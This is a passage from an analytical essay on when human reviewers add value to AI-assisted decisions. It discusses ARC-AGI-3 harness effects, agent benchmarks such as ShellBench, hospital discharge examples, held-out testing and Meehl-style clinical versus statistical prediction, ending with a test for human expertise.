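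With GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation reported both arrangements. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the 55 games of the semi-private set, for different amounts of reasoning before each move:

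| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Context management mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

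Astra's 62.7% score reflects both the levels it finished and the number of actions it took, so it should not be read as the share of games won. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would get about the same score. But ARC Prize's description suggests that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works, so Astra probably lost most of its points on levels it never finished.

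The standard figure is better for comparing suppliers, and the adapter figure is closer to what a customer gets with the provider's recommended settings. Deployers need to know which setup theirs resembles. OpenAI tells developers to use its newer interface and keep the model's reasoning from one step to the next. A company that connects the same model through an older interface may get considerably worse performance than the 99.9% it is paying for.

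### What the high scores leave open

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's score depended on heavy prompt optimisation and proprietary scaffolding. OpenAI's announcement says the two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and later results at least partly support this. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from three companies above 97%, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Small differences between these scores mean little because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness.

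Many other models still score near the bottom on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test with static puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored almost the same on the older test, 83.9%, but 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. An organisation that runs a small or cheap model therefore can't assume that its model copes with new situations because the most expensive ones do.

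The games also leave out much of what makes unfamiliar cases difficult in real work. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. A player can press a key to see what happens, but a caseworker can't refuse someone benefits as an experiment. The game also doesn't change while the player thinks. The instructions don't explain how the game works, but they do say that it is a game and that the model has to win, so the model doesn't have to detect that there is something to work out. The surgeon's file arrives among hundreds of ordinary files, and the system first has to detect that it is different.

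### Butter, toothpaste and telephone calls

Tests in the physical world are less predictable. In Butter-Bench, the company Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and asked them to "pass the butter". The company chose a simple robot so that failures would come from poor planning rather than physical clumsiness. The job had six parts, such as finding a package and inferring which delivery probably contained butter. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people under the same conditions. One model turned on the spot several times. Another, faced with a faulty charging dock, wrote long monologues about its falling battery and offered no practical solution.

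These models date from 2025, before the sharp rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the 40% is a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. But progress on puzzle games may not carry over to moving around a real office.

In September 2026 Meta was testing a "human concierge" for Muse, its personal AI agent, which calls American businesses to book appointments, check stock or get quotes. According to internal company posts reported by Reuters and cited in Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Muse could hand a request to a trained contractor when it couldn't complete a call. A Meta vice-president reported that human callers succeeded in 95 to 98% of tests and that AI alone succeeded less often.

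Those figures come from inside the company, and without the AI's own success rate nobody can tell how much the human callers added. It is also unclear whether they succeeded through better judgement. One insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised an AI caller. A human caller avoids that problem regardless of judgement, and a more capable model would still fail if the insurer could tell it was an AI.

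Google met the same problem with Duplex, its system for booking tables and appointments by phone. In 2019 people started roughly a quarter of the calls and had to step in on 15% of the rest, so the software handled about 64% of all calls alone. Speech systems have improved greatly since then, but businesses can still refuse to talk to them.

Shopping agents have trouble with facts that change during a task. When TechCrunch asked Perplexity's agent to buy toothpaste, one attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock. The agent appeared to rely on information collected earlier from retailers' websites. More reasoning would not have solved this problem, but checking the stock again would have saved three hours.

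Human help has its own risks. Meta employees worried that the contractors might receive private information they didn't need, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call. A success rate for completed calls would not show either problem.

### People misjudge unfamiliar cases too

The statement that humans solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games is about people as a group. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of individual attempts on the public games, which add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, only about ten points above GPT-5.6 Sol with its better settings.

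If anything, the selection of games favors people, because the designers revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people could finish. The efficiency baseline uses only the people who completed each level, and Astra used fewer actions than the typical person in that group on 96% of levels.

An organisation normally assigns one reviewer to a case. If each reviewer independently had a 42% chance of solving an unfamiliar problem, at least one of three would solve it about 80% of the time. However, the other two might disagree, and the organisation would need some way to tell who was right, because a benefit claim, unlike a game, doesn't show whether someone has succeeded.

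Some participants may have run out of time. They attempted about nine games per 90-minute session, or about ten minutes per game, while the designers allowed for up to about 20 minutes. The results don't separate people who lacked time from those who lacked the right idea or gave up. Hurry probably makes people's judgement worse, because looking for a second explanation takes longer than accepting the first familiar one. For example, a reviewer with ninety seconds per file may see "experienced doctor" and agree with the model's 88%.

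These participants were also new to the games, while a caseworker knows the work. Experience should help with the surgeon's case, especially if the caseworker has already dealt with a foreign nurse or lawyer who had a similar problem. But it may hurt when conditions change. A caseworker who has seen welders find jobs quickly for twenty years has learned from the same past as the model, and may be just as slow to adjust unless they hear about the plant. Exceptions may also be so rare that staff get out of practice at handling them.

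### Holding out a period, a site or a type of case

Developers usually test a predictor on a random sample of past cases that they kept out of its training data. This gives a good estimate of how the predictor will do on more cases from the same places and years, but little warning of how it will do when conditions change (distribution shift), because the test cases come from the same conditions as the training data.

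When conditions change over time, a better test is to train the model on cases up to some date and test it on later ones. The employment office could train it on records up to the end of 2024 and test it on those from 2025. If accuracy falls from 85% on a random sample to 75% on the later year, the office has a rough idea of how fast the model loses accuracy and how soon to retrain it. The test can't show how an unprecedented shock would affect the model unless one happened in the later year.

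OpenAI's cybersecurity results show how much a model's score can depend on the age of the test material. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. The company worried that the models had already seen these weaknesses, so it built a version from those of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop, because the newer weaknesses may have been harder. Still, a buyer who saw only the 100% would have greatly overestimated how well Astra handles new weaknesses.

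Developers can test whether a model depends on a particular office or hospital by training it on all the other sites, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each site. A model may have learned that a certain clinic codes serious cases in a particular way, which does not help it elsewhere. An organisation about to open a new branch can learn more from the worst result among the left-out sites than from the average.

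Developers can test how a model handles rare combinations by removing one type of case from the training data, such as every refugee with a professional licence, and then seeing what the model does with those cases. Nobody can remove them from a commercial language model's training data, but the deployer can leave them out of the instructions and examples used to adjust the system. The foundation did something similar when it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. If the testers had tried only the first game, they would have thought the method worked in general.

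The report should list results for unfamiliar cases separately. If the system has an error rate of 4% on 950 ordinary cases and 40% on 50 unfamiliar ones, its overall rate is 5.8%, which looks acceptable. Staff who haven't handled the same held-out cases before should answer them too, to show whether their error rate on the unfamiliar ones is below 40%.

### Rehearsing invented exceptions

Old records can't contain a situation that has never happened, so somebody has to make up test cases. People outside the project can help, since the designers have already dealt with the exceptions they could think of. A receptionist or a complaints officer, for example, may suggest testing a duplicated identity number. To test an agent, testers can build a simulated environment where its mistakes do no harm, then make an item go out of stock, rearrange a web page or have the other party hang up.

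Testers should mix the exceptions in with ordinary cases without warning the system. They can then record whether it detected the problem, whether it stopped or asked for help, and what it had done before that point. An agent sent to buy toothpaste is much more useful if it reports an empty shelf after two minutes than after three hours, even though the purchase fails in both cases.

Adding reworded cases to the test takes little extra work. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* mentions a medical study in which DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both older models, failed on slightly reworded questions. If rewording a case without changing its facts changes the system's decision, the system was relying on the wording.

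Testers can also check whether a system succeeded by luck, as Opus did in the game with the clicks. They give it two related cases, chosen so that a wrong rule would get the first right and the second wrong. For example, an agent might learn from one invoice that the largest number on the page is the amount due. The next invoice should include a number larger than the amount due, such as the customer's account number.

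Reviewers should go through the same rehearsal. If the organisation can spare the staff, it can give half the reviewers twice the usual time. If the group with more time catches many more exceptions, a lighter workload may help more than a better model or more training. If both groups miss the same exceptions, they probably lack a fact or an idea, and more time won't help.

Twenty invented exceptions are enough to find gross failures, but a system that handles all 20 correctly could still fail on about 14% of similar ones (at 95% confidence). A rehearsal also can't include situations that nobody thought of. For Duplex, Google had experienced operators supervise calls in real time whenever the system entered a new field, until its quality was good enough. An organisation can do the same during the first weeks at a new site or after a change in the law, and add every unexpected case to the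 next rehearsal.

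## Checking whether the system sees the whole situation

People who defend keeping a human in the loop often say that a person sees the bigger picture. This can mean that the person knows facts nobody recorded, notices facts the system overlooks, or cares about more than the system's stated objective. An organisation needs a different remedy in each case, and when the facts were never recorded, the person's advantage may have nothing to do with ability.

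Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to advise on whether a 79-year-old woman can go home on Friday, four days after a hip operation. The system estimates that she has a 9% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days if she goes home, and 11% if she first spends two weeks in a rehabilitation unit, so it recommends home. It leaves out three things:

- Her daughter, who was going to look after her, has told a nurse that she is flying to Spain on Sunday. Nobody wrote this down.
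- An occupational therapist noted that the lift in the woman's building is broken, and she lives on the fourth floor. The note is on page 14 of a scanned document that the system can open.
- The woman's greatest fear is ending up in a nursing home, but the hospital set the system up to minimise readmissions.

The daughter's trip is unrecorded information, a fact that a person knows or can see but that is not among the system's inputs. The hospital can fix this by adding the fact to the inputs. The note about the lift is already there, but the system has to find it and work out why it matters. More facts alone won't settle whether the patient should go to a nursing home, because someone has to decide how much extra risk of readmission is worth accepting to keep the patient out of one.

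### Where a person and a system can differ

The taxonomy by Rastogi and colleagues is a useful check on a list like this because it follows a decision from its aim to the action taken. It has four parts:

| Part of the decision | How person and system may differ | In the discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | They pursue different objectives, or the system predicts a stand-in for what people care about | Readmission within 30 days stands in for a good recovery |
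| Input | Each has information the other lacks | The daughter's trip |
| Internal processing | They draw different conclusions from the same information | What a broken lift means for someone with a new hip |
| Output | They can take different actions | A nurse can phone the daughter |

The two problems under task definition need different fixes. If the hospital measures the wrong thing, it can choose a better measure. But if it cares about several things at once, it needs to decide how to trade them off, and a better measure of any one of them won't settle that.

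The last row is easy to forget. In child-maltreatment screening, a model may only be able to recommend for or against an investigation, while the staff who take the calls can phone other people to find out more. Part of the human advantage is permission to seek missing facts. An organisation could give an AI system a telephone line and the same permission, so this part of the advantage depends on how the organisation sets up the screening.

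Rastogi and colleagues wrote about predictive models, which receive the same set of fields for every case. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as files and email, has to choose which documents to open. It can therefore overlook a fact it has access to, and the taxonomy has no separate category for such omissions.

People also have to consider what information the system has that they lack. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) gives the example of a patient's genome data, which no doctor could read through. In the discharge case, the system may have detected gradual weight loss in six years of records that nobody on the ward has looked at.

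### Facts that nobody recorded

A simulation by Rastogi and colleagues makes it easy to see why missing facts are a problem of access. The outcome is the sum of ten independent facts and some random noise:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + … + X₁₀ + ε

Each fact has a variance of 1, as does the noise. The best prediction from only k of the facts is their sum, which leaves an expected squared error of (10 − k) + 1. A system that sees seven facts therefore cannot get its error below 4, no matter how much data it learned from or how clever it is. If somebody supplies the other three, its error can fall to 1.

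Suppose a reviewer sees only the three facts the system is missing. Combining them with the system's seven would reduce the error from 4 to 1. But her own estimate, based on those three facts alone, has an error of 8, so replacing the system's estimate with hers would double the error. A person with valuable information can therefore make the result worse if she can only choose between her answer and the system's.

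The simulation results are consistent with this. When the person and the system had no facts in common, the best combination tended to mix both estimates in each case. When they shared most facts, it more often used only one of the two estimates for a given case. Rastogi and colleagues worked out these combinations on the test cases themselves, so a real team would probably do worse. Real facts are also seldom independent, so a system can partly infer a missing fact from the others. For instance, it may infer from a patient living alone that they have nobody to cook for them, since this is often the case.

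Some unrecorded facts are ordinary. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) mentions preferences that patients tell their doctor but never reach the medical record. *A Bandit Model* mentions detailed health records that are not yet electronic, which staff could simply scan.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency* also suggests a way to look for unrecorded facts that staff use. The hospital trains a model to predict what staff decided, rather than what happened to the patient, using only the recorded fields. When the model can predict a discharge decision almost with certainty, unrecorded facts can't have made much difference to it. When it can't, staff either used something that isn't in the record or decided similar cases inconsistently, and asking them about a few dozen of these cases should help to show which. The method misses rare facts. If a carer went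 abroad in one of 200 otherwise similar cases, staff decisions would still look 99.5% predictable. The method might have missed Adam Hart's catheter for the same reason.

Recording everything would be expensive and would put a lot of private information into the system. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues describe in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (2026) how a company's knowledge is scattered across software, manuals and its staff's experience. They want companies to write down more of what things mean and which rules apply, since companies now concentrate on past data and procedures. They also warn that what is written down can differ greatly from what people do.

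One of the paper's proposals is for a system to check whether it has the knowledge a case requires, and to ask a person if it doesn't. The example is a paint inspection system that encounters a new car part, but this is a position paper and reports no test of the idea. The idea seems promising for the car part because the system can detect that the part is unknown. But nothing in the patient's record shows that her daughter is leaving, so the system would have no reason to ask. It would work better for staff to ask every family a fixed question, such as who will be at home for the next seven days.

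*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes an experiment in which telling people what the system couldn't see changed how they combined the information they had but did not necessarily improve their predictions.

### Facts in the files that the system overlooks

The more documents an organisation lets the system access, the more the system can miss. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with 100 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, replying to a clinic or checking freight charges. The tasks were based on more than 10 million requests that people had made to personal assistants. Each request is short, but the agent receives a workspace with a median of 188 files, including emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages, some of them out of date.

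Twelve models tried each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. All but one did this in five harnesses, for a total of 53,100 runs, or 531 per task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest at 18.8%.

Astra succeeded on all three attempts at 48.8% of tasks and on at least one attempt at 75.1%. If every attempt at every task had had a 62.5% chance of success, all three would have succeeded on only 24% of tasks, so the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Astra got about half the tasks right every time, about a quarter wrong every time, and the remaining quarter right only some of the time. Comparing repeated runs would reliably expose only the tasks with mixed results.

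Ninety of the tasks each have a list of criteria, typically seven or eight, and a run fails if it misses any of them. Small failure rates on each criterion add up, as on any long task, so results on individual criteria show what the agents overlooked more clearly than the overall pass rate does.

In one task, the agent's plan had to either keep a child's school pickup covered between 3:45 and 4:10 p.m., with a backup, or leave out a work call. Of the 531 submissions, 422 (79.5%) failed this criterion, but an answer that didn't mention the pickup at all also failed. Koc and colleagues found that omissions also counted as failures for six of the ten most-failed safety criteria among the tasks they plan to release, and they conclude that these criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete. Omitting the pickup may be a serious mistake, or the parent may not need a reminder, and the count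 doesn't separate plans that clashed with the pickup from answers that omitted it. A task about freight charges gives clearer evidence of harm, because omissions did not count as failures there and 214 of the 531 submissions (40.3%) recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

Another task shows how a low pass rate can hide good work. The user asks the agent to choose a restaurant for four friends that evening and to name the exact files that determined the choice. An old web page lists one restaurant as open, but its manager has since emailed that it is closed for a private party. Another has a table free only at its more distant branch. A third charges £38 a head, which seems close to the group's usual spending, but a 13.5% service charge raises it to £43. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. The agent had to find all this among 180 files, and it chose the right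 restaurant in 522 of 531 runs. Yet only 152 runs passed, and 331 failed solely because the agent didn't name all the required sources. The user had asked for the sources, so the agent did fail to follow instructions in those 331 runs, but it had noticed the facts needed to choose the restaurant.

Koc and colleagues also rescored the runs without certain criteria. Astra's pass rate rises to 74.7% without the criteria for naming sources and handling outdated information, and is 70.5% if only naming sources is left out. The 70.5% figure is probably better for judging what agents overlook, because relying on an outdated page is one way of missing the current one.

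Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, did most of the grading. When people regraded a sample of individual criteria, they confirmed 186 of the 198 passes but only 64 of the 80 fails, and only 10 of the 17 fails on safety criteria. The tasks were also screened partly for difficulty, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests go wrong.

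Most importantly for human oversight, Koc and colleagues report no pass rate for people, so their results show that agents are unreliable at this kind of work but not whether people are any better. A stranger reading 188 files before writing a short note would miss things too. The child's parent would probably remember the pickup, but mainly because they already know about it. If so, a reviewer hired to check the agent's notes would lack that advantage.

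*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) found a similar weakness. It tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which the request left out constraints, such as privacy, that an agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Those models are now old, and a language model simulated the surroundings.

Reading more does not reliably solve the problem. In ShellBench, models read on average 61% more text from files in the Claude Code harness than they usually did, but that harness had the lowest average pass rate. Harnesses also differ in other ways, so the extra reading may not be the cause. More reasoning helped the leading models a little. Astra rose from 60.1% at its lowest setting to 64.3% at its highest, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19 points. *AURA* (2026) proposes a more targeted step. Before looking anything up, the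 agent estimates how far the literal question falls short of what the user probably needs, and it uses this estimate to decide how much to check.

A deployer can check whether the system is overlooking information by running the same case twice. In the discharge case, testers first leave the therapist's note on page 14, then copy its sentence about the lift into the request. If the system recommends home the first time and rehabilitation the second, it overlooked the note, and better search or a separate field for stairs should help. If it recommends home both times, it probably fails to infer why the lift matters, and finding the note sooner won't help. The testers should include some patients who live on the ground floor as a control.

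### Aims wider than the stated objective

Suppose the hospital also estimates each patient's chance of moving to a nursing home within a year, and for this woman it is 12% if she goes home now and 6% if she goes to rehabilitation first. Going home now still gives her the lower risk of readmission. The system can calculate all four percentages, but the choice also depends on what she values. She might gladly accept two more points of readmission risk to halve her chance of moving to a nursing home, while another patient might accept almost any risk to sleep in his own bed.

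Often the remedy is to ask. Once a patient has stated a preference, staff can record it like any other fact. AI systems can do some of the asking, although they seem to need structure. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes *OntoAgent*, a system that questions people about the software they want. It scored 0.55 at bringing out unstated wishes about style, while models that conversed freely scored below 0.01 because they rarely raised the subject.

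Asking beforehand works less well when people don't yet know what they want. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) use the term "target emergence" for cases where an aim becomes definite only as people react to drafts and alternatives. Someone may think that cost and quality matter equally, then see that all the options cost about the same and start to care mostly about quality. Fourati and colleagues argue that this reason for involving people would remain even if AI systems became better than people at everything else, whereas reasons based on people's current advantages may fade. Their argument is conceptual and seems right for essays, designs and many medical choices. But it supports involving the person whose aim it is, so a hospital reviewer who approves discharges on a patient's behalf also has to ask the patient.

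Other work requires a sense of what matters that specialists share but find hard to write down. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

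The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing servers, running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. For one paper, the question was how to detect distribution shift in a model for tabular data. The agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours after small tests, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

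The agent's own final review raised much the same objection, that the failure of six hand-made measures doesn't show that others would fail. In both projects, AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts considered fatal, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. A checklist of possible problems is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, because an agent can find the decisive objection and still give it too little weight. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers might have rejected any paper, and neither of these was good enough to test that.

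Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement of AI is near. No human researchers worked under the same six-day limit, so the comparison is with papers that took months. A second attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but newer models might do better.

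Before seeing any results, nine of the team's eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. People who study AI agents can be this wrong about where agents will fail, so a manager's untested impression of what the software lacks deserves little trust.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months of everyday research work, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The company says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Very little of the text its coding agents produced was high-level planning, though this may be because researchers preferred to do the planning themselves.

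The intervention figure is weaker evidence of human judgement than it may seem. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The figure also counts a researcher who rescued a failing project the same as one who supplied a missing detail or changed her mind. An organisation can learn more from its own logs by noting for each intervention whether the person supplied a fact, pointed to a fact the agent already had, or changed the aim. If people mostly supply facts, the organisation should improve its records before it hires more reviewers.

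### An inventory for one decision

To find out what a person contributes to a particular decision, staff can list what they see, whether anyone could record it, what it would change and who would notice if it were missing. For the woman with the new hip, the list might look like this:

| What a person sees | Could staff record it? | What would it change? | Who would notice its absence? |
|---|---|---|---|
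| The daughter leaves on Sunday | Yes, with a fixed question to the family | Arrange home care or delay the discharge | The nurse who spoke to her |
| The lift is broken | Already in a scanned note; a field for stairs would make it easier to find | Rehabilitation until the repair | The occupational therapist, or the ambulance crew on the day |
| She is unsteady when she turns | Partly, with a timed walking test | More physiotherapy | The physiotherapist |
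| She says she can manage, and her daughter looks doubtful | Hardly | Another conversation before anyone decides | Someone in the room with both of them |
| She dreads a nursing home | Yes, once somebody asks | The choice between home and rehabilitation | The patient |
| The consultant has a feeling that she will do well | Yes, as a score | Unknown until someone compares such scores with outcomes | Probably nobody |

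The consultant signs the discharge, but she isn't the obvious person to notice any of the first five. If she approves it from her office with the same record on her screen, she may add very little, however experienced she is. The hospital could move the approval to the ward, or give the nurse and the therapists a power Hart didn't have, to stop a discharge until someone has answered their objection.

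Staff should then estimate how often each fact comes up and how often it would change the decision. Suppose the ward discharges 400 such patients a year, and in 12 cases an absent carer would change the plan. Asking each family takes a minute, or less than seven hours a year in total. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file needs about 67 hours and will find none of the 12, because the fact isn't in the file. No form will reliably capture the daughter's doubtful look, so it is a better reason to keep a person in the decision, provided that this person meets the family.

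Staff will forget things if they draw up the list from memory. They can add to it by reviewing recent readmissions and asking what somebody knew at the time that didn't reach whoever, or whatever system, made the decision. They should review some uneventful discharges in the same way, because after a readmission people easily convince themselves that they saw it coming.

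## Testing whether a person's judgement adds anything

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts Professor Glotz will go to the cinema this Friday, because he goes on 90% of Fridays. An observer who knows that Glotz has just broken his leg puts the chance near zero. The case remains a natural argument for letting experts overrule formulas. Meehl accepted that the observer could be right about Glotz, but he still favoured formulas for most predictions of this kind. The usual explanation is that people too often think they have found an exception like the broken leg.

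A broken leg is a rare and nearly conclusive reason to overrule a formula, but most of the reasons people notice are common and weak. Suppose a formula always predicts a visit and is right on 90 of 100 Fridays. Glotz has his leg in plaster on two of the ten Fridays when he stays at home, so an observer who overrules the formula only on those two is right 92 times. If she also overrules it on 20 Fridays when he looks tired, and he stays at home on four of them, she gains four correct predictions but loses 16, and is right only 80 times. This happens even though looking tired doubles his chance of staying at home, from 10% to 20%. A sign is worth acting on only if it makes staying at home more likely than going out.

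*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes Meehl's reply to the clinician who says "This one is different". Meehl says that someone should count how often the clinician is right when he feels this way, and ignore him if he still does worse than the formula. The same rule can be applied to a hospital consultant who feels that a patient with a new hip will do well, even if nobody knows where the feeling comes from.

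### Clinicians against formulas

The earliest study Meehl found dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board in Illinois. Burgess chose 21 factors, such as a prisoner's age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every factor in his favour and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one offended again. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men:

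| | Correct when predicting that a man would keep his parole | Correct when predicting that he would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The differences are mostly small, but the psychiatrists could call a man uncertain, an option the score did not allow. A clerk working out the score by hand could have matched the two psychiatrists.

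Later reviews found much the same. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht, the mechanical method was more accurate by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of the 136 comparisons, and the clinicians were more accurate by that much in less than 6%. The other 48% were close to ties. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) searched 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13% more accurate in the most stringent set of studies.

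Formulas and experts did about equally well in about half of the comparisons, so the common summary that formulas beat experts is too strong. When a decision needs only accuracy and the two are tied, the formula is still the better choice because it costs almost nothing to run.

These results are weaker evidence against a reviewer who has information of her own. In Meehl's question, the clinician and the formula receive the same data, so studies that follow his design test how well people combine facts. People are fairly bad at this, but a nurse who has heard that a patient's daughter is leaving for Spain adds a fact the formula lacks. Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

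### What an average rewards

Recht argues that the contest is rigged, in the sense that formulas win almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average. Take all the patients with the same file, and let q be the share of them who later return to hospital. If someone predicts a probability p for each of these patients, and the score is the squared difference between the prediction and what happened (1 for a return and 0 otherwise), the average loss is:

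q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Nobody who sees only the file can reduce the first term on the right. The second term is zero when p equals q. The best prediction is therefore the rate for the group. Past records give a good estimate of that rate as long as the future resembles the past.

Suppose 30 of 100 patients with the same file return. A formula that gives each of them a 30% chance has an average loss of 0.21. A doctor gives half of them a 50% chance and the other half 10%. If her distinctions are unrelated to who returns, her average loss is 0.25, so treating the patients as individuals has made her predictions worse than the formula's. But if her distinctions match the outcomes well enough that 25 of the 30 who return are among those she gave 50%, her loss is 0.17, which is lower than any formula that uses only the file can achieve.

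Recht has two further objections to letting the formula make the final decision. First, rates change, and medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years. An organisation can check for this by testing the formula on recent cases. Second, the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. It is reasonable to want a decision-maker to share that concern, but this is not evidence that a reviewer predicts better than the formula.

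### The question in symbols

Let X stand for the system's inputs, H for the expert's judgement and Y for the outcome. The expert adds no information if

P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X)

An expert's judgement adds nothing to a prediction if, once you know what is in the file, learning what the expert thought does not change the odds of the outcome. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it Y ⊥ H | X, where Y is the outcome, H is the expert's judgement and X is the information in the file.

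Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, built a test of this condition. They first show why comparing the expert's accuracy with the algorithm's is not enough. In their example, the outcome is the sum of a recorded value, an unrecorded value and random noise. The algorithm uses the recorded value precisely. The expert sees both values but registers only whether each is high or low, and her predictions also vary at random. She can easily be much less accurate than the algorithm, yet her judgement contains information about whether the unrecorded value is high or low, which no algorithm can extract from the recorded one. An organisation that kept only the more accurate of the two would lose this information.

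If X includes everything the system receives, a positive result means that the expert knows something no algorithm could work out from those inputs. If X is only the system's score, she may know an unrecorded fact, or she may just interpret the recorded ones better than this system does. Hemmer and colleagues call these two advantages information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. The test is therefore worth running both ways. If the expert clearly adds to the score but adds nothing to the full inputs, even with plenty of cases, the organisation could get the same benefit from a better model.

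### Swapping judgements between matched cases

Alur and colleagues need only past cases with their inputs, the expert's judgements and the outcomes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors on the real data.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the expert's two judgements while leaving the outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
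4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000, and see how often the shuffled judgements do as well as the real ones.

The test swaps an expert's judgements between patients with the same file. If she relied only on the file, each patient was equally likely to receive either judgement, so swapping them makes no difference to her accuracy on average. If she knew something more, most swaps will make her judgements less accurate. The share of shuffled sets that do as well as the real one is roughly the probability that she would do this well by chance using only the file.

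A pair is informative only if both the judgements and the outcomes differ, which rules out many pairs. If the expert judged both patients alike, swapping their judgements has no effect, and if both patients had the same outcome, the total number of errors stays the same.

Suppose a hospital finds ten pairs of hip patients with matching records. In each pair, only one patient returned to hospital, and the consultant had worried about only one of the two. She picked the right one nine times. If she had been guessing, the ten pairs could have come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Ten of these contain nine correct picks and one contains ten, so the chance of nine or more is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. The consultant very probably knows something that isn't in the records.

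The chance of getting at least seven of ten picks right by guessing is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 17%. About one guessing consultant in six would do that well, so seven correct picks are weak evidence of skill.

### Emergency doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments between 2014 and 2018 with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates their risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Guidelines treat patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home.

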